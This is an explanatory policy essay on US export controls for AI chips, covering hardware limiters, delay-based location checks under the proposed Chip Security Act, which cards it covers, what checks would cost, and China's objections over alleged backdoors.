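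Researchers disagree about whether consumer cards should have such features. *Secure, Governable Chips* would focus on data-center chips but allows for "some limited mechanisms" on consumer cards if those cards come under export controls. O'Gara and colleagues would consider exempting gaming cards to protect people's privacy. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* returns to the idea of an exchange, in which new restrictions would apply only to chips without secure features such as fixed sets or offline licensing. Ansari rates limits on links between chips as "speculative", the lowest of four levels of readiness, and hardware off-switches one level higher.

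### Cards already sold

Nvidia applied the mining limiter only to new cards, and a limit built into the hardware can't be added to old ones. A firmware limit can be added to some of them through an update. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes a version of offline licensing that manufacturers could introduce within a year, ideally through an update to chips they have already sold. That could work for customers who need Nvidia's support, but a company that runs its own cluster in China could decline the update.

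CNAS estimates that a secure limit would be ready between mid-2028 and late 2030 if Nvidia started work on it now. At the maximum expected production of 3 million RTX Pro 5500s a year, Nvidia could sell between 4.5 million and 12 million unrestricted cards in the meantime. Each card has a TPP of 4,750, so even 4.5 million of them would equal the combined TPP of 1.35 million H100s.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends chips that connect only to an approved list, and it predicts that security features will spread as companies replace old chips with faster ones. This is reasonable for data-center chips, which improve quickly. It's less likely for the cards that Chinese companies can buy without a license. The TPP threshold keeps new cards from being much faster, so a company would have little reason to replace a card that has no limiter with one that has a limiter.

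## Location checks on every chip: the Chip Security Act

A location check helps a regulator work out roughly where a chip is, but unlike a fixed set or offline licensing, it doesn't limit what the chip can do. Manufacturers could add it to many existing data-center chips through a firmware update. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which could make such checks mandatory, but the bill targets smuggling, and cards like the RTX Pro 5500 are legal to ship to China.

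### From delay to distance

The check relies on "landmark" servers at known locations. A server sends a random message, which the chip signs with its secret key, and measures how long the reply takes. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server, since no signal travels faster than light.

In optical fiber, a signal covers about 200 km per millisecond. It has to travel there and back, so

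maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds.

Suppose a company says its H100s are in Singapore, and a landmark server in the city gets a signed reply from one of them after 4 milliseconds. If the signal travels over optical fiber, the chip is at most 400 km away. Even at the full speed of light, 300 km per millisecond, it could be no more than 600 km away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds over fiber.

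The true distance is probably much shorter, because the chip needs time to sign the message, cables take detours, and routers hold messages in queues. If the chip is 20 km from the server, the signal takes only 0.2 milliseconds and these delays make up the remaining 3.8. These delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so the server can repeat the test and use the fastest reply. A slow reply is weak evidence of where the chip is, since one that takes 40 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from a busy network in Singapore.

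With several servers, a regulator can narrow the location to the area where the servers' circles overlap, as O'Gara and colleagues explain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) still describes the method as relatively low in precision. This imprecision hardly matters in Singapore, but Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a reply from there would have to arrive within 1.4 milliseconds to rule China out.

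A smuggler can easily delay a chip's replies, but that only makes the chip seem farther away, which doesn't help someone who wants a chip in Shenzhen to appear to be in Singapore. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that a fast private line could make a chip seem closer. This would fool a check that assumes ordinary internet speeds, but not one that assumes the speed of light. A more capable smuggler could take over a landmark server, or extract the chip's key and use it in a computer in Singapore. The check also can't detect a diversion during shipping until somebody installs the chip and connects it to the internet.

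The same paper estimates that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100.

### What the bill requires

In June, the bill's House sponsor proposed adding a version of it to the annual defense bill (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The amendment would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to China or another country under a US arms embargo.

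A delay-based check is only one of the options. Commerce could instead accept on-site audits, or regular statements from a trusted American company that it still controls the chips. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, these would be the deadlines:

| Time after enactment | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | July 2027 | Commerce reports on which mechanisms it plans to propose |
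| 270 days | September 2027 | proposed rules |
| 1 year | December 2027 | final rule and first requirements |
| 2 years | December 2028 | report on stronger mechanisms |
| up to 4 years | December 2030 | Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms |

Lawmakers have weakened the bill since May 2025. The version introduced in the U.S. Congress that month specifically required location verification within 180 days. According to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 required exporters to report failed checks, but under the June version, the final rule only "may include" such a duty. Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, which would give a company time to move chips before an inspector arrives.

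The June version doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (a feature that disables a chip outside a permitted area) or any hardware change. Commerce could waive the requirements if foreign competition made them too great a burden on American companies.

The March vote was 42 to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office. On December 3, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bill and two others to the defense bill. His was the last approval needed, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, but congressional leaders had not yet released the final text. One of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The RTX Pro 5500 is a Blackwell chip but is far weaker than the generation's data-center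 chips, so the exact definition will determine whether the ban covers it.

The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the March version of the bill would require ten additional government employees and cost $12 million through 2031. The estimate excludes manufacturers' spending on the checks because the office treats the checks as conditions of an export license.

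### Which cards are covered

The June text applies to products in certain export-control classes, mainly those for advanced chips and the computers that contain them. It excludes products that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centers.

| Product | In a listed class? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200, B300, L4 | yes | yes |
| H20 | apparently not | only if Commerce considers it "substantially similar" |
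| RTX 4090, RTX 5090 | yes | no, because they are gaming cards |
| RTX Pro 5500 | only if its TPP is 4,800 or more | no, unless it counts as a data-center product |
| RTX 4090D, RTX 5090D V2, RTX 5080 | no | no |

The bill's first version probably covered the RTX 4090 and 5090. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* reports that this version listed the advanced-chip classes. Both cards belong to those classes, and the exception for products outside data centers came later.

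### Permitted cards in China

Extending the bill to every card wouldn't solve the main problem, because location checks can find chips that are somewhere they aren't allowed to be, and below-threshold cards are allowed in China. Even perfect checks on three million RTX Pro 5500s would show only that the cards had reached their buyers.

The Act could increase demand for permitted cards. Even at twice the manufacturer's price, smuggled B300s are far cheaper than RTX Pro 5500s for the same training work. If location checks made smuggling much harder, some of the smugglers' customers would turn to workstation cards. China would still lose computing power overall, because the same money would buy less of it.

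A check on gaming cards would be more useful against smuggled RTX 5090s. Nvidia has never sold the card in China, so a signed reply from there would be good evidence of smuggling. The signing key would be inside the GPU, so it would survive if a workshop moved the chip to a new board, while a serial number printed on the old board would be lost. If the retailer had recorded who bought the card, investigators could trace it to the first buyer.

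But the owner could block the messages. A missing reply is a warning sign when a data-center operator has promised to keep its chips reachable, but gaming cards stop replying every time their owners switch off their computers. Many never come back online because they break or are put away. A regulator would learn little from a missing reply unless the card stopped working without regular checks, and that would amount to offline licensing.

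Location checks might also reveal large concentrations of permitted cards. If 20,000 RTX Pro 5500s responded from one company's network with nearly the same delay, they would probably be in the same place. About 2,000 are enough to reach the supercomputer rule's performance limit. The check couldn't prove that the cards fit within the rule's space limit, because a signal's round trip across a 20-meter hall takes 0.2 microseconds, far less than the random variation in network delay. The result could still give BIS grounds to send Nvidia a letter requiring a license.

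This depends on the companies under suspicion cooperating. Nvidia could make replies a condition of sale, and a large customer that wanted more cards might agree. Sales records would provide much of the same information without replies. The June text would let Commerce keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user, and Congress could extend that power to large orders of permitted cards.

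### What it would cost to check every card

At the mid-2025 rate, manufacturers would ship about 46 million desktop graphics cards a year, so about 230 million would have the feature after five years. The memory shortage has probably reduced sales since mid-2025, and laptops would add to the total.

The servers would be cheap. If each card answered once a day, they would receive about 2,700 replies per second. Even at the top of the estimated range, $12.5 million a year is only 27 cents per new card. Protecting the keys would cost more:

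| Addition | Assumed cost per card | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark servers | 5 to 27 cents | $2.5 million to $12.5 million |
| Basic protected storage for the key | $1 to $5 | $46 million to $230 million |
| Strong protection against physical attack | $50 | $2.3 billion |

The storage cost is a guess, and could be close to zero for cards whose chips already have a suitable key. Covering only the most powerful models would be far cheaper. If those models made up 2 percent of sales, protected storage would cost at most about $5 million a year.

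Following up on failed checks would probably be the bigger burden. A home internet connection can easily add 20 milliseconds of delay, which corresponds to 2,000 km, while Seoul is less than 400 km from the Chinese coast. Many honest gamers in South Korea could therefore never prove that they were outside China. If only 1 percent of the 230 million cards needed a closer look each year, there would be 2.3 million cases, which at half an hour each would take well over 500 full-time employees. Most would be false alarms, because even 100,000 smuggled cards would make up less than a twentieth of the cases.

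Some machines in laboratories, film studios and military offices never connect to the internet. Smugglers could easily exploit an exemption for these machines, but requiring them to connect would create the security risk their owners want to avoid. Resale is also a problem, because a person who sells a used card may not know where it goes next, and if the register still lists the first buyer, investigators could pursue the wrong person.

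Privacy is a stronger objection for gaming cards than for data-center chips. Each check links a card's permanent identity to an internet address, so a series of checks on a laptop would show where its owner had traveled. The system could reduce this risk by storing only whether a card had passed, but then it couldn't detect concentrations of cards, which is its main potential use against clusters of permitted cards.

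### Nvidia's software and the industry's objections

Nvidia has developed its own location check. Its optional Fleet Intelligence software helps data-center operators monitor large numbers of GPUs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a feature that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it communicates with Nvidia's servers, reportedly starting with Blackwell chips.

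According to Faisal, Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026, that it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software, which had been optional for all customers. Faisal writes that the software can track processors for US government audits.

This weakens one of the industry's objections. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. Foster said Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company didn't respond to requests to confirm his account.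 Nvidia's own software is better evidence that the method works, at least for customers who cooperate.

The security objection deserves more weight. Firmware that answers outside messages gives attackers another target, and a database of where the world's AI chips are would be valuable to spies and thieves. Supporters can reply that the chip only has to sign a short message, which requires no access to the customer's data, but the check's safety will depend on the firmware. The June text also directs Commerce to prioritize reducing cybersecurity risks when it considers stronger mechanisms.

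Supporters argue that the current system doesn't work well enough. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said exporters need confidence that their chips won't reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that smugglers are bringing computers with the company's chips into China.

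### China's questions about the H20

The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in its H20 chip. Washington had agreed to allow H20 sales again about two weeks earlier. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

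Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that week that a hidden kill switch would help hackers, and distinguished it from optional software controlled by the owner. The regulator published no technical evidence, and China had a commercial reason to steer companies toward domestic chips.

The suspicion had some basis, because a chip that can sign messages has part of what a location check needs. But a signing key doesn't let anyone control the chip remotely, and Nvidia would still need software that contacts its servers. An operator can look for that traffic and block it.

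China also objects to the legislation itself, and in July it denounced the plan to add the three chip bills to the defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If the US required location checks on workstation cards, the Chinese regulator would have a much better argument for banning the cards than it had for banning the H20. A Chinese ban would stop official sales of the cards, which the check itself couldn't do, but Washington would have no control over how long the ban lasted.
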